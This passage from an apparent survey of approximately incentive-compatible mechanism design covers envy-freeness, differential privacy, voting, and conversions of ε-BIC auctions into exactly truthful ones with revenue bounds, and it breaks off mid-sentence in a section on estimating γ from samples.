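A mechanism is envy-free if no participant prefers what another receives. Azevedo and Budish proved that an envy-free mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if it also treats participants anonymously. In a large market, a participant who poses as another type gets roughly what that type was already getting, and envy-freeness means that she doesn't prefer this to what she gets by reporting her own type.

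Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, apply this argument to bundles of indivisible goods, such as a sequence of dormitory rooms over several years. Bundles make it hard to use lotteries. Suppose two students are to occupy rooms A and B, one each, for two years. One has an even chance of A in both years or B in both, and the other has an even chance of A then B or B then A. On average each room has one occupant each year, but no assignment can satisfy both lotteries, because if one student keeps the same room, the other must too. Echenique and colleagues therefore choose a single lottery over complete assignments.

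Their mechanism starts from a hypothetical economy with infinitely many people, in which the designer knows the share of each type. She finds an allocation there that is envy-free and Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. She also finds welfare weights for which this allocation maximises weighted welfare. For the real population, she considers the lotteries that maximise reported welfare with the same weights and chooses the one closest to the hypothetical allocation. The result is always feasible and Pareto-optimal according to the reports. For any γ > 0, nobody can gain more than γ by lying if the population is large enough and the mix of reported types is close enough to the one the designer assumed.

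This guarantee is stronger than Azevedo and Budish's in that it holds for a participant who knows all the other reports. It also allows the other reports to be false, provided that the overall mix stays close to the assumed one. A large random population will usually meet this condition if the designer has the right shares and people report honestly. Echenique and colleagues show that the mix then differs from the assumed one by more than η with probability at most $1/(N\eta^2)$, which is 4% for $N$ = 10,000 people and η = 0.05. A larger population doesn't help if the designer has the wrong shares. The mechanism also assumes a fixed list of types with known utilities, which is a strong assumption about students' preferences over four years of rooms.

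When each participant receives a single object, the designer can be more specific about the size of γ, because the possible gain from misreporting is at most of order $1/N$ plus the distance between the reported and assumed mixes. In a random population that distance is typically of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it will usually be the larger term.

### Participants who stay large

Adding participants doesn't make the gain from misreporting vanish for those who keep their influence, such as the prosumers (consumers who also produce electricity) in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*. Buyers in this market report their demand a day ahead, and a real-time market then covers any shortfall. With $n$ participants on the demand side, an ordinary consumer's gain from under-reporting shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But a prosumer who under-reports enlarges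 the shortfall and sells electricity into it at a higher price. However large $n$ is, her gain stays above a positive amount that depends on her share of real-time generation and on the costs of the available generators.

In public data from three European countries, the volume sold a day ahead is persistently below actual consumption, especially overnight and in the evening. The paper attributes the gap to strategic under-reporting, because forecasting errors would not all go in the same direction.

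Its remedy is for the operator to forecast the shortfall with and without each participant's report, and to add a charge that depends on how the report affects the forecast's accuracy. A heavier charge does more to deter prosumers from lying, but it also costs honest participants more if their demand happens to differ from the average. As the market grows, the best setting of the charge makes the remaining gain from lying and the cost to honest participants vanish at the same rate. Consumers need no such charge, because their small size alone leaves them little to gain from lying.

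A mechanism can also give one participant among many a large influence. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) describes a group of people who each prefer either the beach or the mountains but also want company. A coordinator sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half report that they prefer it, and otherwise sends everyone to the mountains. This rule is perverse, but nobody wants to go to one place alone when everyone else is going to the other. If mountain lovers have a bare majority, any one of them can send the whole group to the mountains by reporting that she prefers the beach. This doubles her payoff from 5 to 10, however large the group is.

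### Adding noise

The coordinator could prevent this by making the outcome random, with probabilities that change only slightly when one report changes. Computer scientists developed a precise form of this idea to protect personal data. A mechanism $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports $t$ and $t'$ that differ in one person's report and for every outcome $o$,

$$\Pr[M(t) = o] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(t') = o].$$

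With a small ε, an observer learns little about any individual from the outcome. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), pointed out that the individual also has little to gain by lying. Suppose her utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and let $t$ contain her honest report and $t'$ her lie. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(M(t'))] = \sum_o \Pr[M(t') = o]\, u(o) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \sum_o \Pr[M(t) = o]\, u(o) = e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[u(M(t))].$$

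Her gain is therefore at most $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[u(M(t))]$, which is no more than $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. For ε = 0.05, γ is about 0.051. The argument requires no payments and no knowledge of what participants want.

The true limit is about half of this. Let $p$ be the probability of some set of outcomes when she is honest and $p'$ the probability when she lies. Privacy requires $p' \le e^{\varepsilon} p$ and also, for all the other outcomes, $1 - p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p')$. Together these give

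$$p' - p \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

or about 0.025 for ε = 0.05. The same bound applies to her expected utility, which is the average, over all thresholds between 0 and 1, of the probability that her utility exceeds the threshold.

Privacy also limits how much a group can gain by lying together, whereas exact strategyproofness generally does not. If $k$ people coordinate their lies, $k\varepsilon$ replaces ε in the bounds. For ten people and ε = 0.05, the sharper bound is about 0.24, so privacy protects only against small groups unless ε is much smaller.

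McSherry and Talwar also gave a general recipe, the exponential mechanism. The designer gives each outcome a score $q(t, o)$, such as total welfare, and works out the most that one report can change any score, $\Delta$. She then draws an outcome with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, q(t, o)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

Changing one report multiplies each of these weights by at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ and their sum by at least $e^{-\varepsilon/2}$, so no outcome's probability rises by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Outcomes with higher scores are exponentially more likely to be chosen, so with probability at least $1 - \beta$, the chosen outcome's score is within $\frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{K}{\beta}$ of the best, where $K$ is the number of outcomes.

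Suppose a company sells software to buyers who each value a copy at between 0 and 1 dollar. The score of a price is the revenue it would bring according to the reports, and one report changes that by at most a dollar. With 100 possible prices and ε = 0.05, there is a 99% probability that the company loses at most 368 dollars compared with the best of these prices. Noise also works best in large markets, because this bound does not depend on the number of buyers. If values are uniformly distributed, 368 dollars is 15% of the 2,500 dollars available from 10,000 buyers, but only 0.15% of the 250,000 dollars available from a million.

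Pai and Roth describe an application to traffic navigation, in which a service asks drivers for their destinations and suggests routes. Drivers may lie about where they are going to influence the routes of others. Pai, Roth and two co-authors designed a mechanism that adds noise so that each driver's report barely affects the suggestions the others receive. Reducing the noise improves the routes but gives drivers more reason to lie. With $n$ drivers, the best compromise limits the total gain from lying or ignoring the suggested route to order $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many drivers.

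### If every report is nearly as good

The privacy inequality holds in both directions, so any report is nearly optimal, including an honest one. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that participants therefore have no particular reason to be honest. They add that a lie can even be better than the truth in every case, and that such lies can lead to a bad outcome for the designer.

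In the software sale, suppose buyers can decide whether to buy after seeing the price, and they expect it to be about $0.20. A buyer who values a copy at $0.90 has no reason to report more than $0.20, since a higher report would only make prices above $0.20 more likely. If everyone with a value above $0.20 reports $0.20, that price looks best to the company. With uniform values, the company earns $0.16 per potential buyer instead of $0.25, a loss of more than a third, even though each buyer gains almost nothing from her own lie.

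Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding, so that a buyer gets a copy exactly when her reported value is at least the price. A buyer who exaggerates her value may then have to pay more than the copy is worth to her, and one who reports zero gets no copy. This discourages extreme lies, but it probably does little against the lie in the example, because a buyer who reports 0.20 still gets a copy if the price is 0.20 as expected.

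Nissim and colleagues go further and punish all lies. With a small probability $q$, their mechanism picks an outcome at random, without using the scores, and makes all participants act as if their reports were true. Otherwise, it runs the exponential mechanism. In the software sale, the company would occasionally draw a random price and hold buyers to their reports. A buyer who values a copy at 0.90 but reported 0.20 could not buy one at any price in between.

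In one example from Nissim and colleagues, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person then attends her favourite of the two. Her utilities for the three programmes are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The government usually picks a pair with the exponential mechanism, but with probability $q$ it picks a pair at random and assigns people according to their reported rankings. If someone has swapped two programmes in her ranking, there is a 1/3 chance that a random pick selects those two, and she then loses at least 1/3. The possibility of a random pick therefore reduces her expected utility from lying by at least $q/9$. They show that lying gains her at most 2ε under the exponential mechanism, so honesty is strictly optimal if $q/9 \ge 2\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.005, a $q$ of 9% is enough. With 100,000 people, the exponential mechanism comes within 0.023 of the best average utility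 with 99% probability.

The tolerance is then only a step towards exact truthfulness. As the population grows, the designer can reduce ε and $q$ together, and the expected loss of average utility falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But she must be able to force people to act on their reports. The punishment also breaks differential privacy, as *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) notes, although David Xiao later found mechanisms that are both private and exactly truthful. Even under those mechanisms, a participant who cares enough about her privacy may prefer to lie.

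Where payments are possible, the designer doesn't need the punishment. Pai and Roth report Huang and Kannan's result that the exponential mechanism for welfare maximises expected welfare plus a multiple of the lottery's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The entropy term acts like the fixed bonuses in an affine maximiser, so VCG-style payments make honesty exactly optimal. The case for tolerating a small γ is therefore stronger when payments aren't possible.

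### Voting

Voting is the clearest case because so few voting rules are exactly strategyproof. Gibbard showed in 1977 that even a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter or allow at most two candidates to win. Random dictatorship is one such lottery, but it gives a candidate whom 10% of voters rank first a 10% chance of winning.

Gabriel Carroll measured how much a voter can expect to gain by voting strategically under ordinary voting rules if she treats the other ballots as independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose her favourite has no chance under plurality rule, and each of 10,000 other voters is equally likely to vote for either of the two leading candidates. The leaders tie with probability about 0.008. Voting for the leader she prefers then turns a coin toss into a certain win, so with utilities between 0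 and 1 she gains at most 0.004 in expectation. With a million other voters, she gains at most 0.0004. Carroll found that several rules with a reputation for resisting manipulation do worse than plurality by this measure.

The worst-case γ for plurality is still 1 however many people vote, but adding noise can lower it too. Eleanor Birrell and Rafael Pass proved in 2011 that every deterministic voting rule has a randomized rule close to it that is approximately strategyproof.

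One such rule uses the exponential mechanism and scores each candidate by how few ballots would have to change for that candidate to win under the original rule. One ballot changes any score by at most 1. With three candidates and ε = 0.05, no voter can gain more than 0.025, even if she knows every other ballot. With 99% probability, the winner is someone who would have won under the original rule if at most 228 ballots had been different. In an election with a million voters, a difference of 228 ballots could matter only if the result was extremely close. In a club with 300 members, the random draw would often choose someone other than the original rule's winner.

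## What a tolerance is worth in revenue

Some of the neural auctions described earlier earned more than any truthful auction can if bidders report honestly. A tolerance γ is worth the extra revenue a seller can earn from honest reports by using a γ-incentive compatible mechanism instead of the best truthful one. If she can make every γ-incentive compatible mechanism truthful while losing at most $L$ in revenue, the tolerance is worth at most $L$, because otherwise a converted mechanism would earn more than the best truthful one. Conversely, if some γ-incentive compatible mechanism earns $G$ more than the best truthful one, any conversion of it must lose at least $G$.

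### A discount for a single buyer

With one buyer, a short argument converts a γ-incentive compatible mechanism into an exactly incentive compatible one. Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, credit it to Noam Nisan. Suppose that in the original mechanism, a buyer who reports a value $v$ between 0 and 1 gets the item with probability $x(v)$ and pays $t(v)$ on average. The seller makes a menu of every probability and payment pair that some report would produce, cuts all the payments by the same fraction $d$, and gives the buyer the option that is best for her reported value. Honesty is now exactly optimal, because the menu doesn't depend on her report.

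Let $v'$ be the report whose option the buyer with value $v$ now gets. The old mechanism offered her at most γ for switching to it, and under the new prices she likes it at least as much as her old option:

$$v\,x(v) - t(v) \;\ge\; v\,x(v') - t(v') - \gamma,$$

$$v\,x(v') - (1-d)\,t(v') \;\ge\; v\,x(v) - (1-d)\,t(v).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$t(v') \;\ge\; t(v) - \frac{\gamma}{d}.$$

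The discount works because it is larger on expensive options. A buyer who switched to an option cheaper by more than γ/d would lose more than γ in discount, and without the discount she would have gained at most γ by switching.

If the original mechanism earned $R$, the new one therefore earns at least

$$(1-d)\left(R - \frac{\gamma}{d}\right) = R - dR - \frac{\gamma}{d} + \gamma.$$

A larger discount directly reduces revenue by more, but it keeps buyers closer to the options the seller intended for them. With $d = \sqrt{\gamma}$, the loss is less than $2\sqrt{\gamma}$, since $R$ is at most 1. For γ = 0.0001, a 1% discount makes the mechanism exactly incentive compatible and reduces revenue by at most 0.02.

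The best choice of discount is $d = \sqrt{\gamma/R}$, which leaves at least $(\sqrt{R} - \sqrt{\gamma})^2$. This can't exceed the revenue $R^*$ of the best exact mechanism, so

$$\sqrt{R} \;\le\; \sqrt{R^*} + \sqrt{\gamma}.$$

If the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, $R^*$ is 0.25, and a tolerance of 0.001 can raise revenue by at most 0.033. The argument works for any distribution and for a sale of several items, as long as there is only one buyer.

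### Selling to a buyer who settles for nearly the best

The discount argument gives an upper bound but doesn't show whether any mechanism comes near it. Balseiro and colleagues looked for the best γ-incentive compatible mechanism for selling one item to one buyer. In their model, the seller knows the distribution of the buyer's value, and the buyer accepts any outcome within γ of her best. If several reports would get her such an outcome, she makes the one that is best for the seller.

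When γ is zero, the best mechanism is the posted price $p^*$ that maximises $R(p) = p(1 - F(p))$, where $F(p)$ is the probability that the value is below $p$. For a value uniform on $[0,1]$, $R(p) = p(1-p)$ and the best price is 1/2.

A seller with a tolerance of γ can charge $1/2 + \gamma$ to a buyer who reports at least that much, and 1/2 to a buyer whose report lies between 1/2 and $1/2 + \gamma$. An honest buyer falls in the higher group with probability $1/2 - \gamma$ and then pays γ more than before, so revenue rises by about γ/2. For γ = 0.001, the increase is about 0.0005, or 0.2% of revenue.

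A slightly better version charges the buyer her own report up to a cap, like the earlier example with prices between 0.5 and 0.6, but with a range of prices only γ wide. Balseiro and colleagues proved that the best mechanism without randomness always has this form. Some online advertising platforms have used it. Its extra revenue is still only proportional to γ, and in the uniform case is $\gamma/2 - \gamma^2/4$, practically the same as before.

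Randomness lets the seller do much better. Keep γ at 0.001 and consider this mechanism for the uniform case:

1. The seller draws a secret price $p$ uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. The buyer gets the item if her report is at least $p$, and then pays $p + 0.01$.
3. For reports below 0.47, the surcharge of 0.01 would make an honest buyer lose money on average. The seller reduces the payment for these reports so that an honest buyer breaks even.

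Without the surcharge, honesty would be exactly optimal and the seller would earn 0.2492 on average, slightly less than from a fixed price of 1/2. An honest buyer wins half the time, so the surcharge adds 0.005. The reduced payments in the third step cost the seller less than 0.00001. Total revenue is therefore 0.2542, a gain of 0.0042, which is about eight times the gain from the fixed prices.

The buyer has little reason to lie, even though the surcharge is ten times γ. Her best lie is usually to report 0.01 less than her value, so that she wins only when the full price is below her value. This changes the outcome only if $p$ falls within 0.01 below her value, which happens with probability 1/10. The lie then saves her 0.005 on average, so her expected gain is 0.0005. Buyers with values near 0.47 can gain up to 0.001 by claiming one of the reduced payments. If the seller instead added an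 avoidable surcharge of 0.01 to a fixed price, every buyer with a high value could save the whole 0.01 by reporting a lower value.

So spreading the price out weakens the incentive to lie, and it costs the seller little because revenue is nearly flat around the best price. How flat it is determines what the tolerance is worth. Suppose revenue falls by about $|p - p^*|^{\alpha}$ as the price moves away from $p^*$. Then, ignoring constants:

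- Spreading the price over a range of width $h$ costs $h^{\alpha}$.
- With a surcharge $s$, a lie matters with probability $s/h$ and then saves an amount of order $s$, so the buyer's gain is $s^2/h$. Keeping this below γ allows $s = \sqrt{\gamma h}$.
- The surcharge stops being worth the spread when $\sqrt{\gamma h}$ equals $h^{\alpha}$, that is, when $h = \gamma^{1/(2\alpha - 1)}$. The gain is then of order $\gamma^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)}$.

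Balseiro and colleagues proved that a seller can always gain this much for small γ, and that she can gain no more, apart from a possible factor of $\log(1/\gamma)$. Their upper limit requires that revenue have no other local peak, and they conjecture that the logarithm is unnecessary. Because the gain is of larger order than γ, the optimal mechanism has to randomise, although the best exactly incentive-compatible mechanism is a posted price.

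Uniform, exponential and many other distributions have $\alpha = 2$, so the gain is of order $\gamma^{2/3}$. At γ = 0.001 this is 0.01, ten times γ, and at γ = 0.000001 it is a hundred times γ. The gain shrinks towards order γ when the revenue curve nearly has a sharp kink at its peak (α near 1), and approaches the $\sqrt{\gamma}$ of the discount argument when the curve is almost level (α large). These orders leave out constant factors. In the uniform case with γ = 0.001, the secret-price mechanism and the discount argument together place the largest possible gain between 0.0042 and 0.033.

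To prove the upper limit, Balseiro and colleagues kept only one constraint for each type, which stops that type from making one particular lower report. A seller with fewer constraints can earn at least as much, so her maximum revenue in this easier problem is an upper bound on her maximum in the original. The hard part is choosing which lower report to rule out for each type. Myerson's lemma lets a designer of exact mechanisms compute the payments from the allocation rule, but with a tolerance the payments also depend on which lie is best for each type.

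The gain disappears if the buyer finds her best lie. In the example, she would then in effect face a secret price between 0.46 and 0.56, and the seller would earn about 0.249, less than from posting a price of 1/2. The seller therefore risks losing about 0.001 for the chance to gain 0.004.

### Matching bidders to sampled types

Balseiro and colleagues leave open the question of which mechanism is optimal for several buyers. But there are methods for converting approximately truthful mechanisms into exactly truthful ones in that case, and these limit how much revenue a tolerance can add.

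Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, computed nearly optimal auctions of several items by rounding all possible values down to a coarse grid and solving for the best auction. The rounding left bidders with small gains from lying, which had to be removed to make the auction exactly incentive compatible. Discounts don't remove these gains when there are several bidders, because a discount that leads one bidder to switch to a more expensive option also changes what is left for the others, what they pay and which lies help them.

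Their solution lets each bidder pose as another type, but in a way that the other bidders can't notice. It starts from a mechanism $M$ that is γ-incentive compatible in the Bayesian sense, so that no type can expect to gain more than γ when the others are honest. The types of different bidders must be independent. For each bidder, the auctioneer does the following:

1. She draws a large number of "surrogates" from the distribution of the bidder's type. She also draws "replicas" from the same distribution, one fewer than the surrogates, and adds the bidder's reported type to them.
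2. For every replica and surrogate, she works out what the replica would gain on average by reporting the surrogate's type to $M$, if $M$ charged a fraction $d$ less than it does.
3. She treats these gains as the replicas' values for the surrogates, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total value, and computes VCG payments for it. She pairs any replicas left over with the remaining surrogates at random.
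4. She runs $M$ on the surrogates that the bidders' own types obtained. Each bidder receives what her surrogate wins, and pays the surrogate's discounted payment plus the VCG payment. A bidder whose type was left over in the matching gets nothing and pays nothing.

The result is exactly Bayesian incentive compatible. An honest bidder's type is a random draw like the other replicas, and every surrogate goes to exactly one replica, so her surrogate is a random draw from the same distribution as her type. The other bidders therefore face the same distribution of reports as when everyone reports honestly to $M$. So the auctioneer has computed the gains in the second step correctly, and with VCG payments a bidder does best by letting the auctioneer use her true gains. If the others lie, the computed gains may be wrong, so the guarantee is only Bayesian.

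The revenue bound repeats the discount argument. With enough draws, nearly every replica could have a surrogate of its own type, and the best matching must be worth at least as much as that one. Since no type gains more than γ from a lie in $M$, the payments of the chosen surrogates can be at most about γ/d lower on average. If $M$ earned $R$ from $n$ bidders whose values lie between 0 and 1, the new mechanism earns at least

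$$(1 - d)R - O\!\left(\frac{n\gamma}{d}\right),$$

and with $d = \sqrt{\gamma}$ the loss is of order $n\sqrt{\gamma}$. For Bayesian mechanisms with independent types, a seller thus can't gain more than this from a tolerance, however many items she sells.

The conversion can violate budget limits, as Daskalakis and Weinberg note. Under the standard bound, it also needs more than $T/\gamma^2$ replicas for a bidder with $T$ possible types, which is more than a million for 100 types and γ = 0.01.

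### Exactness from samples alone

The second step is the main obstacle because the gain from a report is an average over everything the other bidders might report. With ten bidders who each have 100 possible types, the other nine can report $10^{18}$ different combinations. The auctioneer could estimate the averages from a sample, but the matching would then sometimes be wrong, and honesty would again be only approximately optimal under VCG payments.

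*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by choosing the matching at random. It builds on a method by Dughmi and co-authors, in which the probability of matching a replica to a surrogate rises exponentially with the replica's gain from that match. This lottery has the same form as the exponential mechanism, so payments can again make honesty exactly optimal. A procedure called a Bernoulli race can draw from the lottery with exactly the right probabilities, even though the auctioneer sees only random samples of the gains and never learns their averages.

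The earlier method was designed to preserve surplus and matches every replica, which can ruin revenue. Suppose a seller charges 1 for an item that a buyer almost always values at 1 and otherwise at 0. A buyer with value 0 would usually find only surrogates that buy the item, so the seller would have to compensate her for the price. But buyers with value 1 could then claim the same compensation by reporting 0, and revenue would fall almost to zero. Cai and colleagues therefore let replicas go unmatched and show that the compensation still needed is small.

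Their conversion loses revenue of order $n\sqrt{\gamma}$. The auctioneer needs only samples of the bidders' types and the ability to run $M$ on any reports, and the running time is polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and the total number of types. The conversion requires that one participant can be excluded without affecting the others, which is possible in an auction but not in a decision about whether to build a bridge. For decisions where this is impossible, Cai and colleagues give another conversion, which requires complete knowledge of the type distributions. If each of $n$ participants has at most $m$ types, it loses revenue of order $nm\gamma$.

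Even a polynomial running time can be too long when there are many items, because a bidder with ten possible values for each of ten items has ten billion types.

### Keeping the surplus intact

A seller such as a government may care about surplus as well as revenue, but a conversion by matching can reduce surplus by leaving a type unmatched or giving it the wrong surrogate. An earlier conversion by Bei and Huang preserves surplus, but it can lose all revenue because it ignores the original mechanism's payments. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives a conversion that never lowers expected surplus and loses little revenue when the number of types is small compared with $1/\gamma$.

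They represent each participant's types as points and draw an arrow from one type to another if the first likes the second's expected outcome and payment at least as much as its own. The designer then repeats two steps until no type gains from posing as another:

1. If the arrows form a loop in which at least one type strictly prefers the next type's treatment, she moves every type in the loop to the next one's outcome and payment. Nobody in the loop is worse off, and if the types are equally likely, revenue is unchanged. If some types are more likely than others, she moves only a fraction of the probability of each.
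2. If there is no such loop, she picks a type that gains from lying and that no other type strictly wants to imitate. She lowers its payment, and lowers by the same amount the payments of all types from which a chain of arrows leads to it. She stops when one of the gains disappears or a new arrow forms.

The first step costs no revenue, and the second doesn't change who gets what. The total revenue loss is at most $\gamma \sum_i |T_i|$, where $|T_i|$ is the number of participant $i$'s types. If a single buyer with equally likely types faces a menu of only $C$ options, the bound uses $C$ instead of $|T_i|$. The mix of outcomes also stays the same on average, which would help a company that has already planned its warehouses around expected sales.

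An example of theirs with one buyer shows how the conversions differ. The buyer has 100 equally likely types. Ninety-nine of them value option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0, while the last values option 1 at $1 + \gamma$ and option 2 at 10. The mechanism sells option 1 to the ninety-nine for 1 and option 2 to the last type for 10, so only the last type gains by lying, and it gains γ. Conitzer and colleagues lower the price of option 2 by γ, which costs γ/100 on average. Daskalakis and Weinberg discount both options by the same fraction, which has to be at least γ/9 to make the last type prefer option 2. This costs at least 0.12γ on average, twelve times as much. Bei and Huang's conversion makes both options free.

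In other cases small gains from lying add up. Suppose a buyer has $m$ equally likely types, and type $j$ values option $j$ at $j\gamma$, option $j-1$ slightly less, and every other option at zero. The mechanism gives each type its favourite option and charges its full value. Each type except the first can then gain almost γ by posing as the type below. To make type 2 honest, the seller must lower type 2's price from 2γ to about γ. Type 3 would then gain about 2γ by posing as type 2, so its price must also fall to about γ. The same happens with each higher type until everyone pays about γ, and the seller loses about $(m-1)\gamma/2$ in revenue on average. No conversion that preserves surplus can avoid this, so Conitzer and colleagues' bound is the best possible up to a constant. In their version, type $j$ values the two options exactly equally. The seller could then give each type above the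 first the option below its own and lose almost nothing, so the proof needs the small difference.

| Conversion | Revenue loss | Surplus | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bei and Huang | Can be everything | Preserved | Average outcomes for every report |
| Daskalakis and Weinberg | Order $n\sqrt{\gamma}$ | Can fall | Average outcomes and payments for every report |
| Cai and colleagues, participants can be excluded | Order $n\sqrt{\gamma}$ | Can fall | Samples of types |
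| Cai and colleagues, any outcomes | Order $nm\gamma$ | No guarantee | Full type distributions |
| Conitzer and colleagues | At most $\gamma\sum_i \lvert T_i\rvert$ | Never falls | Average outcomes and payments for every report |

All five require independent types. Ignoring constants, Conitzer and colleagues' bound is better than $n\sqrt{\gamma}$ when each participant has fewer than $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ types, which is 100 when γ = 0.0001. With more types, a seller who cares only about revenue gets a better guarantee from matching.

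### When γ is only an average

Neural auctions limit ex post regret averaged over all types, so a rare type may gain a lot by lying. Conitzer and colleagues' conversion still works, with the same bound, if all types are independent and equally likely. Suppose two bidders each have ten possible values for each of two items, which gives each bidder 100 types. An average regret of 0.0003, like RegretNet's with two bidders and two items, would then limit the revenue loss to 200 × 0.0003 = 0.06, or about 7% of what RegretNet earned. With 100 possible values per item, the bound would be 6, which is useless because the items can't be worth more than 2 in total.

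If some types are rarer than others, no conversion can preserve surplus and always keep the revenue loss small. A smaller version of Conitzer and colleagues' counterexample has one buyer with three types:

| Type | Probability | Values | Gets | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 1/2 | Option 1 at 0.1 | Option 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.001 | Option 1 at 0.9, option 2 at 1 | Option 2 | 1 |
| C | About 1/2 | Option 2 at 0.9, option 3 at 1 | Option 3 | 1 |

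Only type B can gain by lying. It gains 0.8 by posing as A, but B is so rare that average regret is only 0.0008. To make B honest without changing the options, the seller must cut B's price to 0.2. Type C would then pose as B unless C's price fell to 0.3, and revenue would drop from about 0.55 to 0.20. The seller loses this much only if she refuses to give up any surplus. If she gives B option 1 at a price of 0.1, everyone is honest, and she loses only 0.0001 in surplus and 0.0009 in revenue. With one buyer, a seller who cares only about revenue can always avoid a large loss, because the discount argument also works when γ is an average. After the discount, each type chooses an option whose original price is below the type's old payment by at most its regret divided by $d$, and these amounts average at most γ/$d$.

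### Dominant strategies and shared information

All these conversions produce Bayesian mechanisms. Turning an approximately Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism into one with dominant strategies can noticeably reduce revenue even when γ is tiny. In an example that Conitzer and colleagues take from Andrew Yao, two bidders each value each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A mechanism that is γ-incentive compatible in the Bayesian sense earns slightly more than 3.1875, while the best mechanism with dominant strategies earns 3.125. The 2% gap remains however small γ is, because most of it comes from the weaker Bayesian requirement, not the tolerance.

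A fairer comparison starts from a mechanism in which no lie gains more than γ, whatever the others report. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) leaves open whether such auctions can earn much more than exactly truthful ones, and whether a seller can make them exactly truthful at a negligible loss of revenue. Both questions are open even for bidders who add up the values of their items. Wang and colleagues also knew of no way to turn an auction with low average regret, such as RegretNet's, into one where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. For this strongest form of truthfulness, no general limit is known on how much revenue a small tolerance might add in auctions with several bidders.

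When one participant's value depends on what another knows, an arbitrarily small tolerance can be worth a large share of revenue. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a seller has two items, and only bidder 1 knows which is better. Bidder 1 values the better item at $1 + \gamma$ and the other at 1. Bidder 2 values the better item at 2 and the other at 0. The seller asks bidder 1 which item is better, sells that one to bidder 2 for 2, and sells the other to bidder 1 for 1. If bidder 1 is honest, the seller earns 3, the full value of the items.

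Bidder 1 can gain γ by naming the wrong item. She stays honest when item A is better only if A costs her at least γ more than item B, and when item B is better only if B costs her at least γ more than A. No prices satisfy both conditions, so an exactly truthful mechanism has to allocate the items differently, and it earns at most $2.5 + \gamma/2$. Even if γ is a millionth of a cent, about a sixth of the seller's revenue depends on trusting bidder 1 not to lie for a gain of γ.

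## Estimating γ from samples or live bids

A designer who tolerates some gain from lying needs a way to measure it. A short calculation gave an interim gain of 1/4 in the first-price auction for two bidders with uniform values. But designers rarely know the exact distribution of types, and most mechanisms are too complicated to analyze this way. Balcan and colleagues show how to estimate γ from a sample of types instead.

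They estimate the interim version of γ, the most that any type can expect to gain from a single lie when the others are honest. They assume that participants' types are independent. For each participant $i$, the designer does the following:

1. She draws $N$ samples $v_{-i}^{(1)}, \dots, v_{-i}^{(N)}$ of the other participants' types.
2. She picks a true type and a false report for participant $i$, works out what the lie would gain against each sample, and averages these gains.
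3. She repeats this for every pair of true type and false report in a finite set $G$.

The estimate is the largest average she finds:

$$\hat\gamma = \max_{i,\;(v_i, v_i') \in G} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big[ u_i(v_i', v_{-i}^{(j)}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}^{(j)}) \Big].$$

This can go wrong in two ways. The set $G$ may leave out the best lie, and the sample may be unrepresentative.

### Lies between the grid points

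If values lie between 0 and 1, an obvious choice for $G$ is a grid of evenly spaced values. But a participant's utility jumps wherever a slightly different report changes the allocation, and the best lie is often right next to a jump, so a coarse grid can miss it. A coarse grid would be good enough if utility changed gradually with the report.

Balcan and colleagues give an example with a first-price auction, a bidder whose value is 1, and four samples of her rival's value. If the samples are 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, she can bid just over 2/5, win against half of them and keep 0.6 each time. Her average gain is 0.30, and no other bid does better. On a grid of multiples of 1/4, her best bid is 1/2, which gains 0.25. If the four samples instead all lie between 31/40 and 34/40, a bid just over 34/40 always wins and gains 0.15. But on the grid, a bid of 3/4 always loses and a bid of 1 wins without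 any gain, so the estimate for this bidder is 0, the same as in a truthful auction.

One remedy is to build $G$ greedily. For each pair of true type and false report, the designer lists the gains against all $N$ samples. She starts with any pair, then keeps adding pairs whose lists differ by more than ε on average from the list of every pair already chosen. When no such pair remains, the best lie in $G$ has an average gain within ε of the best lie overall. This works for any mechanism, but checking whether another pair remains can be computationally hard. The guaranteed limit on the number of pairs is also very high, about $10^{32}$ for a single-item first-price auction with 100,000 samples and ε = 0.01, although the procedure may well stop much earlier.

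The other remedy is to keep the uniform grid and check that the jumps are spread out. Each sample gives one function from a participant's report to her utility. These functions are $(w, k)$-dispersed if at most $k$ of them jump within distance $w$ of any given point. In the example, the evenly spread samples are (1/20, 1)-dispersed. The bunched samples are only (1/20, 4)-dispersed, because one interval of width 1/10 contains all four jumps.

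Suppose every type is within $w$ of a grid point, and utility changes at a rate of at most $L$ between jumps. Moving a report to the nearest grid point then changes average utility by at most $Lw + 2k/N$, since at most $k$ of the $N$ functions jump on the way, and none can jump by more than 2 when utilities lie between −1 and 1. The gain from a lie compares two utilities, and each depends on a true type and a report. Moving all four to the grid changes the gain by at most

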